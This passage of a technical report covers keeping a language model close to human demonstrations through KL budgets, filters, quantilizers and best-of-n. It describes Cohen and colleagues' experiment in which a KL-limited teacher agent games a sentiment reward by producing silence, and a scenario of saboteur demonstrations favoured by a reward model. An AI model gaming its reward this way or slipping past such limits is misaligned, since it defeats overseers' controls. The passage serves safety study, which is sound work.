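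Chaudhry predicted that training on the curated prompts, which give GRPO a learning signal, would recover most of GRPO's advantage, but it recovered none. Repeating the rejection-sampling process for three rounds, each with samples from the latest model, recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points on the curated prompts. If training had matched the filtered distribution exactly, repetition would have added nothing on those prompts, because every answer would pass after one round. The gain is uncertain, since evaluating the same model on another machine changed accuracy by up to 2.3 points. Chaudhry also cites studies in which filtered fine-tuning with new samples at every iteration nearly matched GRPO.

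The trained model's density ratio can therefore be lower or higher than the filter's cap of 1/a. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning can fall short of the distribution the filter defines. GRPO ran without a KL penalty here, so it could go further and favor a few correct answers over the rest, which would push the ratios for those answers above 1/a.

### When the anchor is itself an imitator

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty usually measures the penalty from an imitator, not from the people it imitates. Cohen and colleagues argue that this becomes dangerous with a capable optimizer, even if the imitator is an ideal Bayesian predictor of a policy that everyone trusts. Their argument has four steps:

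1. In a new situation, the imitator can't be sure what the trusted people would do. It must give some probability to actions they would never take.
2. An agent seeking reward can find those actions and make them common.
3. Policies that get nearly the maximum reward have short descriptions, such as "do whatever raises the reward."
4. A Bayesian imitator that prefers simple explanations is especially reluctant to rule out simple behavior, so switching to it costs little KL.

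The earlier theorem about an agent that waits for an unprecedented event makes these steps precise. Replacing KL divergence with another distance doesn't obviously solve the problem. The paper also considers a limit on total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any event. Under that limit, only actions that maximize the proxy become more likely, even if the anchor copies the trusted policy perfectly.

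To test the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, a language model without fine-tuning, played the student and also served as the anchor. The reward was a sentiment classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. The researchers built the agent so that its KL divergence from Mixtral could not exceed 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation, rather than penalizing the divergence.

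With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave its empty replies a neutral score of 0.5 out of 1. Most of the KL came from the first few silences. After those, Mixtral also predicted more silence, so continuing added little KL. The teacher switched from double to single spacing to fit more empty exchanges into the conversation. With 10 nats, it could not produce silence every time, but it used most of its budget to make silence more likely. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's conversations better than the 10-nat teacher's in 85% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat teacher's in 89%.

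Making conversations longer with the same KL budget did not make silence less frequent, and with a budget of 20 nats it became more frequent. A low KL per token is therefore weak evidence of normal behavior, since an agent can incur the KL of a switch once and then behave strangely for the rest of the conversation.

Cohen and colleagues infer that the 10-nat agent was more than 10 nats from the human process behind Mixtral's training data. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, they doubt that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even one of 22,000 real conversations. The inference is plausible, but it depends on the agent behaving this way almost every time. If the agent did so in half of its conversations, a departure of 10 nats would require the behavior to be rarer than about one in two billion among people, and nobody can look up how common it is. The experiment doesn't test the third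 step, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to reward. It does support the other steps, in a model far from an ideal Bayesian predictor.

Commenters on the forum LessWrong disagreed about how general the problem described by Cohen and colleagues is. One argued that an agent able to extrapolate past rewards to a new situation could probably extrapolate normal behavior too. Another answered that rewards can be extrapolated further, because people can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they would not have taken the steps that led to it. If that is right, an optimizer can remain competent in situations where its anchor no longer identifies normal behavior, as the paper's argument requires.

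A third commenter compared the silent teacher to adversarial images, which fool a classifier through tiny changes. The commenter suggested applying KL penalties at several scales, for example to a summary of the conversation as well as to each token. A summary of repeated silence would look odd even if each further silent turn looked likely. The commenter said that this would need testing, and that a penalty measured from the true human policy would cover every scale automatically.

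### Imitators that can decline to act

The alternative that Cohen and colleagues propose is to change the anchor. Their pessimistic imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrators and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. The leftover probability goes to asking a human for help. In an example made up here, three equally plausible models predict how the staff would handle a complaint:

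| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the policy | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Offer a refund | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Close the account | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | – | 0.20 |

The pessimistic imitator rules out closing the account, whereas a Bayesian imitator would use the average, which leaves a 3% chance of closing it that an optimizer could exploit.

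If the true model of the demonstrators is in the set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than they do. Any system's KL divergence from the demonstrators is then no larger than its divergence from the imitator, so a KL budget measured from the imitator also limits divergence from the demonstrators. The same inequality holds for density ratios, so Taylor's guarantee holds too. A designer can make the true model as likely as desired to be in the set by admitting less plausible models, but this leads to more requests for help.

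Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the cubes of the help-request probabilities have a finite sum over all time. Requests must therefore become rare, but perhaps slowly. If the probability fell slightly faster than one over the cube root of the number of decisions, it would satisfy the bound and could still be about 1% after a million decisions. The larger obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of the imitator. Cohen and colleagues mention using an ensemble of models, but are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible. They also accept that staying close to human behavior could limit what a superhuman system achieves.

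A related method, from *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025), does run on existing models. It combines k models when a designer trusts that s of them are safe but doesn't know which. The algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to it, divided by the average of all k probabilities. After R rejected draws, it abstains. The risk of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. With s = 1 and R = 1, the algorithm gives each output exactly the lowest probability that any model assigns to it, as the pessimistic imitator does.

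The method abstains too often if the models rarely assign high probability to the same outputs. Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap between ordinary language models may shrink exponentially with the length of the answer, so the method suits short or tightly specified answers better than long ones. Its guarantee also depends on at least some of the models being safe. Models trained to imitate the same demonstrations may all give too much probability to the same simple behavior that humans rarely show, and even the lowest of their probabilities can be far above the human one.

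## Keeping an account of the total departure

A designer can account for the total departure from D by recording every selection step and tracking two figures, a limit on the density ratio from D and the KL divergence from D. Multiplying the stages' density-ratio limits gives a limit for the whole system. The stages' KL divergences don't determine the total KL divergence, so the designer has to measure it on the finished system.

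### What the ledger records

Each row lists one stage's anchor, its score, the largest density ratio it allows and its KL divergence. If the anchor is reset every round, the measurement leaves out the earlier rounds. The score column shows which stages share a reward model, where a positive cross-term is expected. The ratio should come from the kind of question on which the stage selects most strictly, since an overall acceptance rate can hide much stricter selection on some questions.

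Steps that people don't think of as training are the easiest to miss. Suppose a developer saves eight checkpoints of a model and releases the one with the best evaluation score. The released checkpoint's rate of harmful answers can't exceed the sum of the eight rates, which is eight times their average. If the ledger's other figures describe an average checkpoint, the selection needs its own row with a ratio of 8. If the developer measured those figures on the released checkpoint, they already include the effect of the selection.

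Users also apply selection when they regenerate answers. Someone who regenerates an answer three times and keeps the best of the four makes any answer at most four times as likely, which raises the running example's limit from 320 to 1,280. If users rank answers exactly as the scorer does, the total KL divergence rises from 4.83 to 6.17 nats. If their taste is unrelated to the score, it rises to 5.47. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists regenerating an answer among the signals that developers could train on. If they did, the user's choice would affect both the answer they keep and the next model. A safety check that blocks an answer and draws another is a filter, with a ratio of one divided by the share of answers it passes.

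Here is the ledger for the running example, without regeneration. The last two columns are the running figures.

| Stage | Anchor | Score | Ratio limit | KL in nats | Ratio limit from D | KL from D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, better half | D | Editors' rating | 2 | 0.69 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Filtered model | Reward model | 10 | 2.30 | 20 | 3.00 |
| Best-of-16 | Quantilized model | Same reward model | 16 | 1.84 | 320 | 4.83 |

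Suppose the developers replace the quantilizer with reinforcement learning and set the KL penalty so that the stage still has a KL divergence of 2.30 nats. The calculation assumes that the reward is Gaussian among the filtered answers and that training reaches its exact optimum.

| Stage | Anchor | Score | Ratio limit | KL in nats | Ratio limit from D | KL from D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, better half | D | Editors' rating | 2 | 0.69 | 2 | 0.69 |
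| Reinforcement learning | Filtered model | Reward model | None | 2.30 | None | 3.00 |
| Best-of-16 | Trained model | Same reward model | 16 | 1.84 | None | 8.62 |

The stage figures are the same in both ledgers, but a cross-term raises the total from 4.83 to 8.62 nats. Best-of-16 raises the average reward by 1.77 standard deviations, and the tilt has a strength of 2.15 per standard deviation, so the cross-term is 1.77 × 2.15 = 3.79 nats. Selecting with a second reward model whose scores were independent of the first's would bring the total back to 4.83 nats.

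The ratio limit also no longer applies. If a harm has a one-in-a-million probability under D, passes the filter and occurs in the highest-reward answers, the first pipeline produces it in 0.032% of answers and the second in about 10%.

### Measuring the total directly

Nobody can compute D's probabilities, so the measurement needs a stand-in for D. The designer can train an imitator on all the demonstrations, before any filtering, and save it. This model is used only to supply probabilities, not to answer customers, and any error in its imitation of D carries over into the measurement.

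Developers who already track KL divergence usually measure it from a later starting point. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model, and sometimes an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint. Measuring from either model leaves out the effect of filtering the demonstrations. Measuring from the saved imitator as well requires one extra training run and one extra pass over each sampled answer.

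For a system that returns its first draft, the estimate is simple. The developer samples answers, adds up the log-probability of each answer's tokens under the deployed model, subtracts the same sum under the saved imitator, and averages the differences. With best-of-n, the system's probability of returning answer y isn't the model's probability of writing it. Writing P for the model that produces the drafts and M₀ for the saved imitator,

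total KL = E_selected[ln P(y) − ln M₀(y)] + E_selected[ln(best-of-n factor)].

Both averages are taken over the answers the system returns. In the reinforcement learning ledger, the first term is 3.00 nats over ordinary drafts but 6.79 nats over selected answers. Adding 1.84 to the selected-answer figure gives the correct total of 8.62. A developer who tried to measure the total directly but averaged over drafts would get 4.83, missing the whole cross-term.

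Beirami and colleagues give the factor exactly. Let F(y) be the probability that a random draft scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two answers tie, best-of-n returns y with probability F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ, and dividing by P(y) gives the factor. For long answers, the usual ln n − (n−1)/n is close enough. For short ones, the developer can use their estimate, in which ε is the probability that the model gave the returned answer:

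(1−ε)ⁿ·[ln n + (n−1)·ln(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + [1−(1−ε)ⁿ]·ln([1−(1−ε)ⁿ]/ε).

On any single draw this lies between zero and the usual formula, so its average settles quickly.

Soft best-of-n, which is more likely to pick high-scoring drafts but doesn't always pick the top one, needs a different estimate. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) analyzes one that uses only the drafts' selection probabilities. It equals ln n minus the entropy of those probabilities. If four drafts have selection probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 and the estimate is 1.39 − 0.94 = 0.45 nats.

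Averaged over many sets of drafts, the estimate is at least the true KL divergence of the returned answers from the drafting model. It is also at most ln 2 (0.69 nats) above the KL divergence of the corresponding exponential tilt, however many drafts there are. A numerical search suggests that the excess may never be above about 0.15 nats. The result holds even if the rewards are unbounded. An earlier guarantee used only the range of the rewards and tended toward β times that range. In one of the paper's examples, this came to 12 nats whether high-reward answers were common or rare.

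Phan and colleagues also give a lower estimate. To get it, the developer takes an answer the system returned, places it among fresh sets of drafts, and calculates how often it would have been selected. The two estimates bracket the last stage's KL divergence. They are less useful for ordinary best-of-n, where all the probability goes to one draft and the upper estimate is ln n. For best-of-16, the upper estimate is 2.77 nats, while the true value is 1.84.

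### What samples miss

Any average over samples can be wrong about events missing from the samples. If none of 10,000 answers shows a certain behavior, the developer can be 95% confident only that its probability is below about 0.03%. A behavior that occurs in 0.02% of the model's answers and in one in a trillion human answers has a density ratio of 200 million and adds 0.004 nats to the KL divergence. There is a 14% chance that it appears in none of the 10,000 answers.

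A better estimator helps with ordinary noise. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) replaces each sampled token's log-ratio with the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at that position, computed by summing over the vocabulary. This estimate has the same expected value and no more variance. But it includes the divergence only at prefixes that the samples reach. In the earlier example of a 100-token passage that reinforcement learning raised to a probability of 1%, nearly all the divergence arises after the first few tokens, and only about one sample in a hundred gets that far.

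Comparing the system directly with the demonstrations, instead of with the imitator, runs into a harder limit. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) considers a tester who knows one distribution completely and has N samples from the other. Without assumptions about the second distribution, no method can guarantee that the KL divergence is larger than about ln N.

To see why, suppose the N samples came from a mixture that draws from the deployed system with probability 1/N and from D otherwise. All N samples would come from D with probability 37%, so the tester couldn't rule the mixture out. The system is at most N times as likely as the mixture to produce any given output, so the KL divergence of the system from the mixture is at most ln N. With 5,000 demonstrations, ln N is 8.5 nats, slightly less than the total in the reinforcement learning ledger.

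The demonstrations can't guarantee an upper limit either. No finite number of them can show whether people give a certain answer once in a billion times or never, and if they never give it, a system that sometimes does has infinite KL divergence from them. Measuring from a saved imitator avoids both problems by assuming something about how people behave where there are no data. The designer should therefore record the number as a distance from that imitator, along with the largest log-ratio in the sample, and read the answer that produced that ratio if it is extreme.

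### Dividing a budget among stages

A designer who has chosen a total can divide it among the stages in several ways. The table, calculated for this report, compares four rules for dividing 4.5 nats among three stages. The last three rows assume exact exponential tilts with Gaussian rewards.

| Rule | Allowance per stage | Total KL, unrelated scores | Total KL, same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal density ratios | Ratio of 4.48 | At most 4.5 | At most 4.5 |
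| Equal KL | 1.5 nats | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Equal square roots of KL | 0.5 nats | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| One penalty measured from D | None | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Dividing the ratio is the only rule that works for every choice of scores. It also gives Taylor's guarantee, here with a factor of 90. The shares needn't be equal, since only their product matters. A designer might well give the largest share to the most reliable score. However, reinforcement learning with an unbounded reward has no ratio limit, so it can't meet any allowance.

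If the KL budget is split equally among the three stages and they all push the same way, the total is three times the budget. An equal split comes naturally to someone who thinks of KL divergence as a distance to be used up. Under the square-root rule, the square roots of the stages' KL figures sum to the square root of the budget, which allows for the worst case among Gaussian tilts. This leaves two-thirds of the budget unused if the scores turn out to be unrelated. Outside the Gaussian case, the rule guarantees nothing, because stages of under 1 nat each can add up to hundreds of nats.

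The fourth rule looks the most direct. It measures the penalty in every training stage from the saved imitator of D, so the penalty limits the total departure, including cross-terms. Best-of-n still needs its own allowance because it happens after training. The rule also has a side effect that could be dangerous.

### A penalty measured from D forgets the filter

If the penalty is measured from D, the exact optimum of reinforcement learning is a tilt of D, so the filter doesn't affect it. Even if training starts from a model of the filtered demonstrations, the objective pulls the model back toward everything the filter removed, except what the reward penalizes.

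Suppose 1% of the demonstrations came from a saboteur, and the developers removed them all. The saboteur knew what raters like, so the reward model scores the malicious answers one standard deviation above the others. If the penalty is measured from the filtered distribution F, the optimum contains no malicious answers. If it is measured from D with the same weight, and βσ = 2, they make up 6.9% of the optimum, which is worse than if the developers had skipped reinforcement learning.

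In practice the pull may be weak. A policy that leaves out 1% of D is only 0.01 nats from D, and a model that has almost stopped writing malicious answers will rarely sample one to reinforce. But this is luck, because it depends on training stopping before it reaches the optimum of its objective.

The designer can avoid the problem and still keep track of the total departure from D. A strict filter that comes first and keeps a fraction a of the demonstrations adds exactly ln(1/a) to the total. The designer can therefore measure the training penalty from F and add ln(1/a) for the filter to get the total from D. If the filter keeps half the demonstrations and the budget is 4.5 nats, 3.8 nats remain for everything else.

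### Whether trusted cleaning should count

Some designers would object to counting the removal of sabotage toward the total departure from D. They want to stay close to D because people's behavior is reasonably safe, and a distribution that includes a saboteur isn't the one they meant to stay close to. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, raises a related problem for quantilizers, which is where "trusted" distributions are supposed to come from. Carefully cleaning the data is one way to produce such a distribution.

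Starting from the cleaned distribution can give a much lower limit on harm. Suppose the 1% of malicious demonstrations always do harm and the rest do harm once in 10,000 times. Suppose also that the later stages multiply ratios by up to 160, as in the running example. Starting from D, the average harm is about 1.01% and the limit is 163%, which rules out nothing because it is above 100%. Starting from the cleaned distribution, the limit is 1.6%.

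There is also a good argument for counting the filter. The people or classifiers who clean the data also select, and they may favor things they never meant to favor, as the quality classifier that promoted leaked benchmark questions did. If reviewers discard half the demonstrations to improve safety, any harm they didn't recognize could become twice as common among the rest. Counting light cleaning adds almost nothing to the total, since removing 1% of the data gives a ratio of 1.01. Leaving filters out would make the most difference for heavy ones, whose side effects are also the hardest to predict.

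Each side is right about some harms. If auditors can recognize a harm, the designer can measure how often it occurs in the cleaned demonstrations and start the calculation from that rate. For harms that nobody has thought of, the only available figure is the bound from D, so the filter has to count in full. In both cases, the designer should keep the filter's row in the ledger and note which starting point each limit uses.

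*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tested different KL penalties during safety training, then fine-tuned the models further. Among settings that kept the model helpful and its answers varied, those with a larger KL divergence gave higher safety scores after the later fine-tuning. A designer who minimized the total departure would therefore have picked a less robust model.

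### Whether total KL predicts anything

Total KL divergence would be more useful if it predicted some observable kind of damage. The best-studied candidate is forgetting, the loss of abilities a model had before training.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use. They used either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, with dozens of settings for each, and tested the resulting models on unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had lost much less of their performance on those benchmarks, although the researchers used no KL penalty.

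To look for the cause in a smaller setting, they trained a simple network to sort pictures of clothing and to label digits as odd or even, counting any label of the right parity as correct. Then they trained it further on the digits alone and watched its accuracy on clothing. A quadratic curve fitted to KL divergence on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both training methods, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. Supervised training on labels chosen to minimize KL divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In the language models, the same kind of curve explained 71% of the variation.

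These figures use KL(original‖trained), which averages over the original model's outputs. The ledger uses the reverse direction, which averages over the new system's outputs, and in the small network it did nearly as well, at 93%. KL(original‖trained) wouldn't work for a whole pipeline because any strict filter makes it infinite.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026), a similar study from about the same time, found a weaker link. It compared fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers, fine-tuning on a larger model's answers, and GRPO, on three tasks: IFEval (following instructions), MMLU (general knowledge) and Countdown. Each cell gives the KL divergence, again KL(original‖trained), and then the average drop on other tasks in percentage points.

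| Model and task | Own answers | Larger model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1,254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

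The correlation between KL divergence and forgetting is 0.52, so a linear fit explains about 27% of the variation. GRPO has the lowest KL divergence and the least forgetting in every row. But of the two kinds of fine-tuning, the one with the higher KL divergence forgot less in four of the six rows. KL divergence predicts forgetting even less well across tasks. The Llama model had a KL divergence of 70.6 nats on Countdown and forgot nothing, while the Qwen model had a KL divergence of 3.0 nats on MMLU and lost 14 points.

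The two results are compatible. Chen and colleagues pooled different models and tasks, and estimated each KL divergence from only 100 examples. KL divergence seems to be a fair guide when a developer compares many runs of one model on one task, but a poor one for setting a single limit across models and tasks. Keeping it low may also not be what protects the older abilities. When Chen and colleagues removed GRPO's KL penalty, forgetting barely changed except for Llama models on IFEval. They attribute the protection to training on the model's own current outputs.

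Another reason for caution is that both studies measured KL divergence on prompts from the new task. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on a sequence of recent and unfamiliar tasks, and found that reinforcement learning did make the models forget earlier ones. GRPO's KL penalty didn't prevent this and slowed learning on the new tasks. The researchers argue that the divergence on the old tasks' prompts is what matters, and prove that the average reward on those prompts can't change by more than √(K/2) times the reward's range, where K is KL(old‖new) over whole answers. At 0.02 nats, an average score on a scale from 0 to 100 can fall by at most 10 points. At 2 nats, the bound allows it to fall from 100 to 0.

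An average can hide the damage even when a developer tests the right abilities. *CFA* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen vision-language models of three sizes on one new domain at a time. Average scores on other benchmarks stayed flat because gains on some offset a drop of up to 67% on a test of counting objects. With every standard defense the paper tried, including a KL penalty, the score on some benchmark still fell by at least 36%.

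Their own method penalizes changes in the model's next-token predictions on sequences of random tokens. It kept the worst loss between 0.1% and 9.1% without using any data about the abilities it protected. According to their analysis, it protects abilities close to the new domain less well. These results suggest that a ledger should report KL divergence separately for each kind of prompt, including kinds that no stage trained on, and that the worst figures should be read before the average.

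Forgetting also differs from the hidden harm in Taylor's guarantee. None of these studies tested whether a larger total departure makes harmful answers more common, so the ratio limit remains the only figure in the account supported by a proof.

### The objection that limits cost too much

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers and rejects quantilizers. It accepts the idea behind them, that a system needs more optimization to game its reward than to find the intended behavior. But it argues that limiting optimization restricts an agent's planning and execution in general, which significantly reduces performance, and it doesn't expect the safety benefit to justify that loss.

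The inequality that limits harm applies equally to success. If people solve a problem once in a thousand attempts, a system with a ratio limit of 320 solves it at most 32% of the time. If people solve it once in a million attempts, the maximum is 0.032%. A strict limit relative to human behavior therefore rules out most of what people would want from a system more capable than they are.

The best reply is that a ledger needn't impose the same limit everywhere. An agent with access to customers' bank accounts could have a limit of 10, while a system that writes mathematical proofs for a computer to check could have a limit in the billions, because a proof that passes leaves little room for hidden harm. Limits would then be strict where mistakes do serious damage and the score is unreliable. The same document says that most of the methods it discusses alongside quantilizers remain untested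 in frontier systems, so its estimate of the lost performance is a forecast. Designers who keep ledgers could measure how much a given limit reduces performance on their own tasks.

For work within the human range, limiting the total departure may also sacrifice less than it seems to. With a Gaussian score, best-of-4 raises the average by 1.03 standard deviations, best-of-16 by 1.77 and best-of-1,000 by 3.24. A 16-fold increase in the ratio therefore gives more than half the gain of a 1,000-fold increase. Some of the score lost to a limit is error in the reward model, and losing that part doesn't hurt users.

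This reply is weakest for capable agents with wide powers. Cohen and colleagues find that a KL limit has to be fairly tight to keep such an agent from near-maximal reward, so designers can't just loosen it until the loss in performance is acceptable. *Embedded Agency* adds that performance seems to improve as the designer adjusts a quantilizer's setting, until a failure that may be sudden. Every test along the way would show the gains from a looser limit but might not show the harm. A designer who means to keep a limit should therefore set it before seeing what a looser one would gain.
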